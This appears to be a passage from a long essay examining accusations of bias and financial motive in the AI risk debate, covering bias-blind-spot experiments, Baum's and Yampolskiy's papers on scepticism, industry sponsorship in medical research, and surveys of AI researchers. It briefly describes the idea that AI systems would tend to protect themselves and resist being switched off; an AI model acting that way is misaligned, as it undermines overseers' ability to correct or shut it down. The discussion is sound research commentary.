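Alexander's last test relies on people being able to notice their own biases. Pronin, Lin and Ross tested this ability at Stanford in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). They gave 24 students neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, and asked how strongly each applied to them and to the average American. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated themselves at 5.31 on average and the average American at 6.75. Because students at a prestigious university might really be less biased than most Americans, the researchers asked another 30 to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, at 5.05 against 5.85.

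Explaining the bias to people didn't help much either. Of 91 students who rated themselves on traits such as dependability and selfishness, 79 rated themselves better overall than the average Stanford student. They then read that 70 to 80 per cent of people overrate themselves in this way. Only 19 of the 79 said their ratings were too flattering. Most said their ratings were accurate, and 13 per cent thought they were too modest.

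The experiment closest to the AI dispute gave two people opposite stakes in the same evidence. Twenty pairs of students took what they believed was a test of social intelligence. The experimenter told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the pairs, the student with the high score thought the test more valid than the partner did. Pronin and colleagues asked the students in these pairs how far each person's score had influenced their opinion of the test. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave their partners 4.30 and themselves 3.57. High scorers saw much more bias in their partners than in themselves, while low scorers saw hardly any difference.

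The students were right to suspect their partners, whose scores probably had affected their judgement, but wrong to think themselves less affected. Similarly, Russell could be right about tribalism among AI researchers and Etzioni right about fear among the advocates, even if neither could see the same fault in himself.

These samples were small, but the main result has held up. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated parts of the work with 969 participants in Hong Kong and the United States. In their largest sample, 621 Americans rated their own susceptibility to bias at 4.69 and other people's at 6.48. After reading that people tend to overrate themselves, only 18 per cent of these Americans and 21 per cent of a group of students in Hong Kong admitted to doing so. The Stanford students in the original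 work had seemed willing to admit to faults that are easy to notice, such as procrastination, but the larger samples rated themselves better than others on those too, by a smaller margin.

Knowing about biases doesn't seem to protect people much from the blind spot. The students in Hong Kong were taking social psychology and had already learned about biases in judgement. An earlier study that Chandrashekar and colleagues cite found no link between cognitive ability and the blind spot. LessWrong's readers, who had been studying biases for a decade, had no obvious reason to think they were exempt.

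This makes Alexander's advice about one's own biases harder to follow than he suggests, though his own example avoids the difficulty. He knew about an experience that might have biased him against communism, so he read the other side without asking himself whether he felt biased. A researcher at an AI company, or at an organisation that raises money to prevent an AI catastrophe, can do the same.

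### Debunking and disagreement

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) uses "debunking" to mean rejecting what people report by attributing biases to them. He asks whether, and how often, this can help someone rationally keep a belief that others dispute. The question arises because disagreement is a reason for doubt. If two equally well-informed people reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, one of them has made a mistake, and neither can simply assume it was the other.

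Debunking can help resolve the disagreement, but showing that an opponent is biased isn't enough. If a sceptic and an advocate are equally informed and equally biased, discounting both views leaves them where they started. Each needs grounds for thinking that the other is *more* biased, which requires judging their own bias, and the Stanford experiments suggest people do this badly. Neither can use the disagreement itself as grounds, since each side's low opinion of the other follows from assuming that it is right.

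This doesn't rule out debunking, but the evidence of bias has to come from somewhere else. Alexander's tests of measurement and of a less biased source are useful because neither depends on the accuser's opinion of their own objectivity.

### Two charges put to the test

Russell's suspicion that tribalism lay behind the AI100 report does poorly on Alexander's tests. Readers already knew that AI researchers had written it. Russell made the charge in public, he didn't include himself, and he measured nothing. Someone could test for the bias by asking researchers the same question publicly and anonymously, then checking whether their anonymous answers were less sceptical. A less biased source is hard to find, since few people outside the field know AI well.

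Taylor's charge about funding does a little better, because many readers probably hadn't known that American computer scientists privately admitted to exaggerating over the Fifth Generation project, though they were a different generation of researchers. But everyone knows that optimism helps companies raise money. She cited a survey in which 73 per cent of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, without comparing them with equally informed people who had nothing to sell. Academics could not easily serve as that comparison, since Alexander noted that many of the people she was criticising were AI professors. He also said that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at non-profits. Although Taylor had seen the AI risk community from the inside, she described other people's biases rather than her own.

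A charge of bias that fails these tests can still be true, but it doesn't yet give listeners a reason to discount anyone's view.

By 2026 Taylor's doubts about the technology looked much weaker than they had in 2019, and the forecasts she called a scam looked much more reasonable. Systems based on deep learning were carrying out long chains of logical inference, which Marcus had thought they had no obvious way to do. One participant in the discussion admitted six years later to having greatly underestimated AI's practical impact, and wrote that its boosters, "whatever their incentives", had been right that people underrated it. The executives' ten-year forecast doesn't run out until 2029, though, and Taylor had said that she wasn't certain AGI would take longer than 20 years.

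Taylor's claim that money influenced the forecasts of 2019 doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If an executive would have predicted AGI within ten years regardless of the evidence, the prediction gave listeners no information, even if AGI arrives on time. But Taylor also wrote that the public was being duped into believing a lie, which can be true only if the forecasts were wrong.

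## 2021: sceptics classed as deniers and compared with tobacco and oil companies

By 2018 the suspicion that sceptics had ulterior motives had appeared in academic journals. That year Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, published two papers on how people doubt and misunderstand superintelligence. In 2021 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, went much further in *AI Risk Skepticism*. The paper compares the AI industry with tobacco and oil companies, and is the fullest scholarly version of the salary argument.

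### Honest and political scepticism

Baum explained in his institute's *October Newsletter* that one of his papers lays out a problem and the other looks for solutions. The problem was that somebody might use scepticism about superintelligence for political ends. Baum called scepticism intellectual if it aims to understand the subject better, and politicised if it aims at something else, such as preventing regulation, though one statement can have both aims. His model for politicised scepticism was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted the idea that the link between smoking and cancer was unsettled and that governments therefore had no reason to act.

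Baum looked for similar behaviour in AI and found only hints of it. Nobody was paying for advertising campaigns, and most of the sceptics he reviewed had no apparent ties to industry. Some academics seemed to want to protect their field from another cycle of hype and funding cuts. An observer had suggested that Mark Zuckerberg played down the danger because Facebook needed people to think of software as harmless, but Baum acknowledged that this might be conjecture. Only two of the 45 AGI projects in his 2017 survey dismissed safety concerns.

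Baum left open whether politicised scepticism would spread, but thought it could be unusually effective if it did, partly because many of the people who best understand AI also build it. He compared this to letting the agronomists who grow tobacco decide whether it causes cancer. AI researchers' role in building the technology is a good reason to be careful with their testimony, but Baum did not claim that it made them wrong, and said that the sceptics might turn out to be right.

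The other paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018), is more psychological. Baum wrote that people resist information that threatens their sense of being good and effective, and that it may be hard to feel effective if computers are about to surpass you. In research he cites, people became more receptive after recalling how they had lived up to their own values. He therefore suggested telling AI researchers that their work is impressive before explaining why it might be dangerous. He left the question of whether they really were protecting their field to future research.

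Baum defines motivated reasoning more loosely than Kunda does. His example is someone who doubts a report that an object rose to the ceiling because objects normally fall. This person has good grounds for expecting objects to fall, but no wish that they do. Kunda tested men as well as women in the caffeine experiment to separate wishes from expectations, and Baum's definition does not distinguish them. Under his definition, an AI researcher who has only seen machines behave as tools would count as a motivated reasoner just for being surprised by the idea that a machine might behave differently.

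Baum was fairer than most in looking for motives on both sides. He mentioned the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who said he had wanted since he was about 15 to build an AI smarter than himself and then retire. Baum added that people who care deeply about extreme risks may be too ready to believe in one, and that they also need reassurance before they hear the opposing case.

He was harder on Steven Pinker, who had written in 2018 that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build AGI. Baum pointed to the 45 in his survey, including one at Harvard, Pinker's own university. He established the error before turning to a possible motive, as Lewis thought critics should, and then cited Émile Torres's suggestion that Pinker dismissed the danger because it spoiled his story of progress. Baum also proposed damaging the reputations of people who spread misinformation, and suggested the message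 "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI". He cited an experiment in which American state legislators who received letters warning them about fact-checkers later made fewer false statements.

Fact-checkers can identify misinformation when the facts are known. Baum conceded that most disputes about superintelligence were unresolved, but he counted any claim that would eventually prove false as misinformation. By that definition, either the sceptics or the advocates were misinforming the public in 2018, but nobody could yet show which group it was.

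### Six kinds of sceptic

Yampolskiy wrote after years of abuse directed at his field. His introduction collects dozens of insults that sceptics had used, among them "luddite", "megalomaniacal" and "AI weenies". He describes sceptics, by contrast, as very smart, ethical and "otherwise wonderful people". But he also sorts them into six types, and each type comes with a reason to discount what they think:

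- non-experts, such as psychologists and web developers;
- "wrong experts", meaning AI researchers who don't specialise in safety;
- professional sceptics, such as Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society;
- people who haven't read the literature;
- people who have met only weak versions of the arguments, or who attack one route to disaster and ignore the others;
- people with a conflict of interest or a bias.

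Some sceptics do fit these descriptions, and Yampolskiy is right that building AI doesn't make someone an expert on its dangers. But his list has no place for someone who has studied the best arguments and reasonably found them unconvincing. It excludes the public and most AI researchers as qualified judges, which leaves only AI safety researchers, and few people choose that career if they think the risk is negligible. Yampolskiy also applies this standard unevenly. He passes on advice that anyone explaining AI risk to the public should mention credible people such as Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, neither of whom was a safety researcher.

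The word "denial" raises a similar difficulty. Yampolskiy adapted a definition of climate change denial to define AI risk denial as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". He reserves "denier" for people who reject even the risks of existing systems. For superintelligence he thinks "skepticism" is the reasonable word, because the evidence is weaker and no such machine exists to test. This distinction is sensible, but he does not keep to it, and by the end of the paper he proposes remedies for "AI risk denialism" among researchers whose doubts were mostly about superintelligence.

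It is also unclear who belonged to the consensus. Yampolskiy finds it in the AI safety community "and beyond it", and cites open letters with thousands of signatures, but people who thought catastrophe very unlikely could also sign the 2015 letter. In his conclusion he writes that most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical, and answers that majorities have been wrong before, for instance about continental drift. That is true, but it also means that disagreeing with a consensus isn't enough to put a sceptic in denial, particularly when the consensus is among people who chose to work on the problem.

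### Sinclair, tobacco and oil

Yampolskiy discusses money last. He lists what AI developers may lose if their work is obstructed, including careers, funding, prestige and stock options. He writes that such developers will find it very difficult to accept that their product may be unsafe and need regulation, and he quotes Sinclair's line in support. He calls the conflict of interest "unquestionable" and says any ethics panel would flag it.

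Yampolskiy is right that the conflict of interest exists. An ethics panel may stop someone from judging a case because of such a conflict, but it doesn't find that the person's opinion is false. Yampolskiy gives no example of an AI researcher whose view changed with their pay, and he doesn't compare researchers who have more to lose with those who have less.

Just before quoting Sinclair, Yampolskiy recalls that tobacco companies told the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and that oil companies rejected concerns about the climate "despite knowing better". He is accusing these companies of misleading people about facts they understood, whereas Sinclair describes a man who fails to understand. The two accusations can't both be true of the same person and the same fact at the same time. To accuse AI companies of concealment, Yampolskiy would have needed evidence of what they knew,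 and he offers none.

He adds some biases that don't depend on pay, such as optimism, confirmation bias, and the threat to self-worth that Baum described. Confirmation bias applies just as well to advocates.

### Objections filed under bias

Most of Yampolskiy's paper lists objections to worrying about AI, with a short reply to each. He divides the objections into six classes, and many of his replies are about the technology rather than anyone's character. But one class, "biased objections", includes the complaint that safety researchers don't write code, the wish to keep quiet to protect funding, and the fear that safety work will slow a project down. It also includes the point that most AI researchers are not worried.

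That point is an appeal to testimony, which a person can make without being biased. It may be mistaken. Yampolskiy says it misrepresents what researchers thought, and surveys could check whether he is right. He also calls it irrelevant, arguing that 2 + 2 would not equal 5 even if every mathematician believed it did. But anyone can check that sum, and few people can check claims about AI risk, so the sensible reply is to ask how well informed the specialists are and how independent they are of one another.

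Yampolskiy calls some of Cegłowski's arguments "so weak they are not worth describing" and gives only their nicknames, such as "Einstein's Cat", "Emus" and "My Roommate". He refers readers to others who had replied. He dismisses the arguments for their quality, not for Cegłowski's motives, so this isn't filtering. But readers of his survey of sceptical arguments don't learn what these arguments were.

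Yampolskiy thinks education may be the only way to reduce denialism. He writes that it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature and remain unconvinced, but some people had done so, including Kruel and Goertzel. A reader who treats continued doubt as a sign of poor study will dismiss every counterexample. Education is also an odd remedy for the financial bias Sinclair described, because it doesn't change a researcher's salary or stock options. If it works, ignorance was probably a bigger part of the problem than money.

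Yampolskiy deserves credit for including some things that accusers usually leave out. He states in his acknowledgements that he would benefit if AI safety flourished as a field and, as a human being, if he were not exterminated. He praises healthy scepticism, noting that early critics of AI tempered its researchers' extravagant predictions and improved the work. He also accepts that safety researchers have their own biases, and proposes "impartial juries" of scientists from other fields to evaluate the evidence for particular claims. These juries would supply the less biased source that Alexander had asked for in 2019. However, the jurors would start as non-experts, the first type on Yampolskiy's list, and would have to rely on the two sides for much of what they learned.

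### The 2023 survey

Yampolskiy returned to the subject in a longer survey with Vemir Ambartsoumean, an independent researcher. The survey sorts objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion", so it labels each objection a mistake before describing it. The computer scientist Michael Littman, for example, had compared designing safety mechanisms for AGI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy classify this as the error of not worrying about what we don't understand, and reply that many publications on AI safety already existed, including Yampolskiy's. Littman could have accepted this and still doubted that the publications would be useful.

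The section on time also cites Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, for thinking it 90 per cent likely that things will go well by default. A 10 per cent chance of things going badly is still cause for concern, and his inclusion suggests that the survey's categories cover almost anyone less worried than its authors.

The survey is inconsistent about motives. Its introduction promises to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but it later says it cannot in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has a hidden agenda, and invites readers to consider the question for both sides. A footnote rejects the idea that AI safety is a scheme to collect money, arguing that if the problem turned out to be easy and all the safety researchers lost their jobs, humanity would still be better off for their having considered it. That may be true, but it doesn't address the charge, which was about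 what the researchers themselves stood to gain.

### What sponsorship does to medical research

Neither survey measures how much a financial interest changes what experts conclude. Medical researchers have measured this, because they have thousands of studies to compare and the papers usually declare their funding. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers together compared more than 8,000 trials.

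Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 per cent of independent studies favoured a product, the second ratio would mean that about 80 per cent of sponsored studies did. Cochrane's reviewers rated the evidence for the first figure as moderate quality and for the second as low quality.

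The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of the usual checks of how well a trial is run. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment. The reviewers concluded that there was a bias that these checks could not explain. This counts against the view that motives never matter so long as readers inspect the reasoning, because a reader who inspected the methods of these trials would often have found nothing wrong. One clue was that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often than in other studies.

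Trials with more industry involvement also tend to have more favourable results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of the 303 trials funded by industry alone, and in 80 per cent of the 106 with mixed funding. This may be partly because companies choose to test products they have good reason to think will work.

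The effect can be far larger where a whole industry is under threat. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors with no declared conflicts of interest rated the reviews' quality without knowing who had written them. Thirty-nine reviews concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and 29 of these were by authors with links to the tobacco industry. After allowing for quality, peer review, topic and year, the odds of reaching this conclusion were 88 times as high for authors with such links. The confidence interval runs from 16 to 477, so the estimate is very imprecise, but even the lower bound is a very large effect. None of the other factors was associated with the conclusion. The other ten reviews that found no harm were by authors with no known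 link to the industry.

A financial interest doesn't always affect research in the way one would expect. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that in animal experiments on these cholesterol-lowering drugs, studies without industry sponsorship gave larger estimates of benefit. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials has good reason to want accurate results from animals first. The sponsored papers still drew favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), although with so few studies this could be chance. An AI company likewise has an interest both in reassuring the public and in knowing whether its systems will do what it wants.

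### What an assigned side does to a prediction

These comparisons can't show that money changed anybody's mind, because sponsors may pick researchers who already agree with them. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to sides. Their subjects, who included law students, read about a motorcyclist who was suing a driver for $100,000 after an accident. One person in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both knew they had read the same material.

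Each nevertheless favoured their own side, both in judging what settlement would be fair and in predicting what the claim was worth in court. The bias in the predictions is more telling because they concerned a matter of fact. Pairs who were further apart were also less likely to settle. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to selective evaluation of the information, which is close to the mechanism Kunda proposed. They also report that making bargainers less biased can reduce the number of failed negotiations. Stark and Milyavsky, who later ran a similar exercise with 468 students from twelve American law schools, treat the bias as well established among both lawyers and students.

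If a randomly assigned role can bias a factual prediction, a career spent building AI could plausibly do so too. But the roles biased both plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions of what the court would award, and someone who joins an organisation for preventing an AI catastrophe has also taken a side. Knowing that both sides are biased doesn't show which is more accurate.

### Industry money in computer science

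By 2021 nobody had run a comparable study on opinions about AI risk, but there was some evidence about who received industry money. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) examined the web pages and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could establish the funding of 149, and 77 of those (52 per cent) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. When they also counted past jobs and funding during graduate study, 84 per cent of the professors they could classify had some financial connection.

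They were interested in the ethics of AI as a whole, including fairness and privacy, and did not ask the professors what they thought about catastrophe. Of the 83 professors working on AI whose funding was known, 48 (58 per cent) had received company money. The share was the same among those who had published on the ethics or social effects of AI (19 of 33). Company funding therefore can't by itself explain why one professor worries and another doesn't, though it might affect what both of them choose to study.

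Abdalla and Abdalla make the tobacco comparison at length, and more carefully than Yampolskiy does. They say that they can't prove any intention to influence academics, that they aren't questioning individual researchers' integrity, and that technology, unlike tobacco, is widely thought to have done more good than harm. They also admit to using the comparison partly for its emotional effect. They report that academics who read early drafts were defensive and could not see how funding might sway research, and that a "negative gut reaction" to tobacco helped to make the point. It may well have helped, but people react that way because of what they know about cigarettes, and their reaction would be just as strong if AI were harmless.

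They found that technology companies also accuse their critics of bias. Google had questioned critical research by the Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit, because its funding came from Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks down

AI companies had a financial stake comparable to that of tobacco and oil companies. In 2021, AI was already worth a great deal to some of the world's largest companies, and regulation could have cost them a lot of money. Such interests have distorted research in other fields, in ways that readers could not detect from the methods, so an AI company's assurance that its products are safe deserves less weight than the same assurance from an independent source.

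Calling the doubters deniers requires showing that they rejected an established finding. When the tobacco companies published their reassuring "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers in 1954, studies of smokers had already linked smoking to lung cancer. Nobody in 2021 could study a superintelligence, as Yampolskiy acknowledged. The case for danger rested on arguments about how such a machine would behave, and informed people disagreed about the premises. A sceptic could have been badly wrong about those premises without being a denier.

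The tobacco industry's intentions are also on record, because litigation had forced its files into the open by 1998. The files showed that companies had privately accepted the evidence on cancer while disputing it in public. Barnes, Hammond and Glantz (2006), in *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, used internal documents to establish why the industry had carried out a study of second-hand smoke that it later cited against workplace smoking bans. Abdalla and Abdalla note that no lawsuit had opened the technology companies' files in the same way. The closest equivalent was a set of leaked Google documents telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. These are evidence of interference, but they don't show that Google had found its AI to be catastrophically dangerous and hidden the result. Such a finding may have existed, but until one came to light,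 the charge of acting "despite knowing better", which was true of the oil companies, was only a suspicion about AI.

A chapter published by the European Environment Agency lists the tobacco industry's main strategies: paying for research that supported its position, suppressing and attacking research that didn't, changing the standards for scientific evidence, and taking its own interpretation of the risks to the press and policymakers. AI sceptics did write for newspapers and magazines, as did the advocates. But Baum found no organised campaign in 2018, and Yampolskiy did not document one in 2021.

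Many of the best-known sceptics, such as Pinker, Shermer and Cegłowski, did not depend on the AI industry for a living. Yampolskiy knew this, since he had classed people like them as non-experts and professional sceptics. Of his six types, only the last concerns pay.

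## 2016–2026: what AI researchers said when they were asked

Kruel had emailed a few dozen people, and Etzioni had asked one question about dates. From 2016, AI researchers answered much larger surveys about how dangerous advanced AI might be, and some of these surveys also collected information relevant to why the researchers disagreed.

The explanations for scepticism predict different results. If pay is responsible, researchers at AI companies should be less worried than academics who know the same things, and people's views should shift when they change jobs. If sceptics haven't heard the arguments for AI risk, researchers who know them should be more worried, and hearing them should change minds. A third possibility is that researchers picture advanced AI differently, some as a tool and others as something with aims of its own. In that case, neither changing jobs nor hearing the arguments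 should change their views much.

The prediction about pay needs to be fixed in advance, because incentive explanations can be made to fit either result. If company researchers turn out to be calmer than academics, someone can say their salaries have blinded them, and if they turn out to be more worried, someone can say they are advertising the power of their product. The prediction from the salary argument, as Yampolskiy used it, is that company researchers will be calmer.

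### How worried they were

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led the longest series of these surveys, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with 2016. The 2022 survey went to researchers with recent papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied (17 per cent). The 2023 survey went to researchers who had published at six venues, and 2,778 replied (15 per cent). AI Impacts had not yet published the 2024 results when it answered its critics in late 2025. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate survey from 2019, to which 524 researchers replied (also 17 per cent).

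| Year of survey | Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction | Share who wanted AI safety research to have higher priority |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | 49% |
| 2019 | 2% | 68% |
| 2022 | 5% | 68% |
| 2023 | 5% | 70% |

The figures in the middle column are conditional on machines one day doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2019 survey used a different definition of safety research, which may explain part of the jump in the last column between 2016 and 2019.

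On these figures, the typical respondent in 2016 already saw one chance in twenty of something as bad as extinction, and so did not think the risk negligible. Etzioni announced that same year that experts saw no threat. The figures make it harder to describe the whole field as in denial, but most respondents weren't safety advocates either. In 2023, 54 per cent said that Russell's main worry, that an advanced AI will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", was a very important problem or among the most important in the field. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Many seem to have been sceptical about its urgency, as Etzioni was.

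Fifty-five per cent of respondents also said that concerns about future risks from AI come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstandings of AI research. Advocates had similarly been saying that researchers doubted the risk because they didn't know the arguments.

In the newest survey, the publication Cybernews questioned only 103 researchers, between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 30 per cent found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible, and only 8 per cent found it not at all plausible. About a quarter thought such systems already existed. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*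 (Sandle, 2026), which appears to cover the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 35 per cent chose a slower one and 39 per cent a faster one, but the questions in the two surveys differ too much to measure a trend.

The money at stake in AI grew enormously over this decade. If pay were the main cause of scepticism, scepticism should have grown too, and these surveys don't show that. This is weak evidence against the salary argument, because AI systems also became far more capable, which could have reduced scepticism and hidden an effect of pay. It is also weak because researchers risk little by saying that safety research deserves a higher priority.

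### The dispute over wording and response rates

Critics, including O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London, doubted that the AI Impacts figures meant much. The UCL team ran its own survey in the summer of 2024 and, in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), compared the 4,260 responses with surveys of the British public. They object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they could forecast, and that asking for a probability of extinction hides researchers' uncertainty. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

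This last point is an argument about bias, and the interest it points to is real. Open Philanthropy, which had also funded MIRI, funded the survey along with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so nobody needed to please a donor. It adds that much of the money went on $50 payments to respondents, to get answers from people who would otherwise ignore the email. Readers have to take the claim about donors on trust, but they can check the survey questions themselves, because Grace and her colleagues published them along with the anonymised data.

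The surveyors themselves point out a problem with the questions. They gave random groups of respondents different versions of the question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent when the question covered AI causing this in any way, and 10 per cent when it covered only AI causing it because humans had lost control of the systems. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable, and respondents evidently did not have a settled number in mind.

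A more extreme case comes from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose respondents were college graduates, not AI researchers. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent among people who answered with a percentage. When the question asked for odds of one in some number, and offered examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median fell to one in 15 million. AI Impacts argues that a researcher who meant one in a million would write 0 or 1 per cent, not 5, and that many researchers wrote 10 per cent or more. This argument is reasonable, and it supports the conclusion that many researchers think the danger is serious, though not the precise figure.

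A low response rate matters if worried people are more likely to reply, and the effect can be large when people choose whether to take part. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk began with a median estimate of around 50 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), while the median among researchers in the AI Impacts survey was 5 per cent. AI Impacts tried to prevent this effect by describing its subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 95 per cent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Only one in ten reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and the median among people who had given the subject little or no thought was also 5 per cent. Committed advocates therefore did not produce the headline figure, but nobody knows what the 85 per cent of researchers who did not reply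 would have said.

The survey by O'Donovan's team had a lower response rate, which the team gives as 7.6 per cent and AI Impacts as 4 per cent. Of the 99,516 researchers invited, the team's figure counts the 7,595 who began the survey, while AI Impacts counts only the 4,260 included in the analysis.

Their best-known result is that 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk when asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They see this as a corrective to safety researchers' emphasis on speculative dangers. But the question measures priorities, and someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance can still worry more about disinformation because it is already here. The team also counted worries about "alignment and control" (4 per cent), "advanced AI" (2 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1 per cent) separately. Even with all of these added together, most researchers named something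 else. The 3 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that catastrophe was not the field's main concern, but it is a poor measure of how many researchers dismissed the risk.

The comparison with the public is more useful for judging motives. Nine per cent of researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 28 per cent of the British public. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers saw no way for AI to improve people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public. But when picking possible harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Researchers differed from the public mainly in expecting more good from AI. People who profit from a technology might well expect more good from it, but so might people who understand its uses or who joined the field because they were hopeful about it.

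### Company researchers and academics

AI Impacts reports that in 2023 the median estimate of existential risk was at least 5 per cent both in industry and in academia. Company researchers as a group were therefore not dismissing the danger. But the two medians could still differ, because each is reported only as "at least 5 per cent", and AI Impacts made the comparison for another purpose, to check whether people who recognised its name were driving the results.

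O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, as one would expect from the salary argument. But researchers in firms were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7 per cent, against 4 per cent in universities), which is the reverse of what would follow if companies profit from exaggerating what AI can do and their researchers' views reflect that interest.

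Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and reports average agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the ones that bear most directly on the risk:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
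| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry researchers were a little more sceptical than academics on the first two statements and a little less on the other three. At most 18 of Field's respondents worked in industry, and with so few people, chance alone would produce a gap about as large as the 0.3 found on the first statement. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is far larger, but people choose safety work because they are worried, so it is weak evidence of how a job affects someone's opinion.

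Even a clear difference between the answers of company and university researchers would be hard to interpret, because optimists may prefer to work in industry and company researchers may know more about the newest systems. Universities also receive industry money, as Abdalla and Abdalla found. The people with the most at stake may be the hardest to survey, since Zhang and colleagues found that respondents to their 2019 survey were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia.

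None of these surveys compared respondents' views of catastrophe with their pay, shareholdings or research grants, or reported whether those views changed when people changed jobs. The salary argument has therefore not been tested directly. Tracking researchers' views through a change of job would be feasible, since Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 participants. Asking researchers whether money had influenced them would not work, because people tend to overlook their own biases (the bias blind spot).

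### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Field thinks that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. One term in the survey was "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro's idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves. The idea is central to the case for worrying, but 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) People who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated. The pattern was stronger for "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with that term, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

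These differences are real but leave most of the disagreement unexplained. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Some of that correlation must come from the safety researchers in the sample, most of whom Field recruited through the fellowship that paid for the survey. Some may also arise because people who fear that machines will resist being switched off have a reason to read the literature on it. The charge of ignorance also applies to the safety researchers, who knew less than the others about some standard ideas in machine learning.

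Field also ran an experiment in which each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts, so the results didn't depend on who chose to read what. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Russell. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the texts had similar effects. Respondents found Russell's the most convincing but mostly kept their opinions. The experiment was a weak test, though, because each excerpt took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people got that far.

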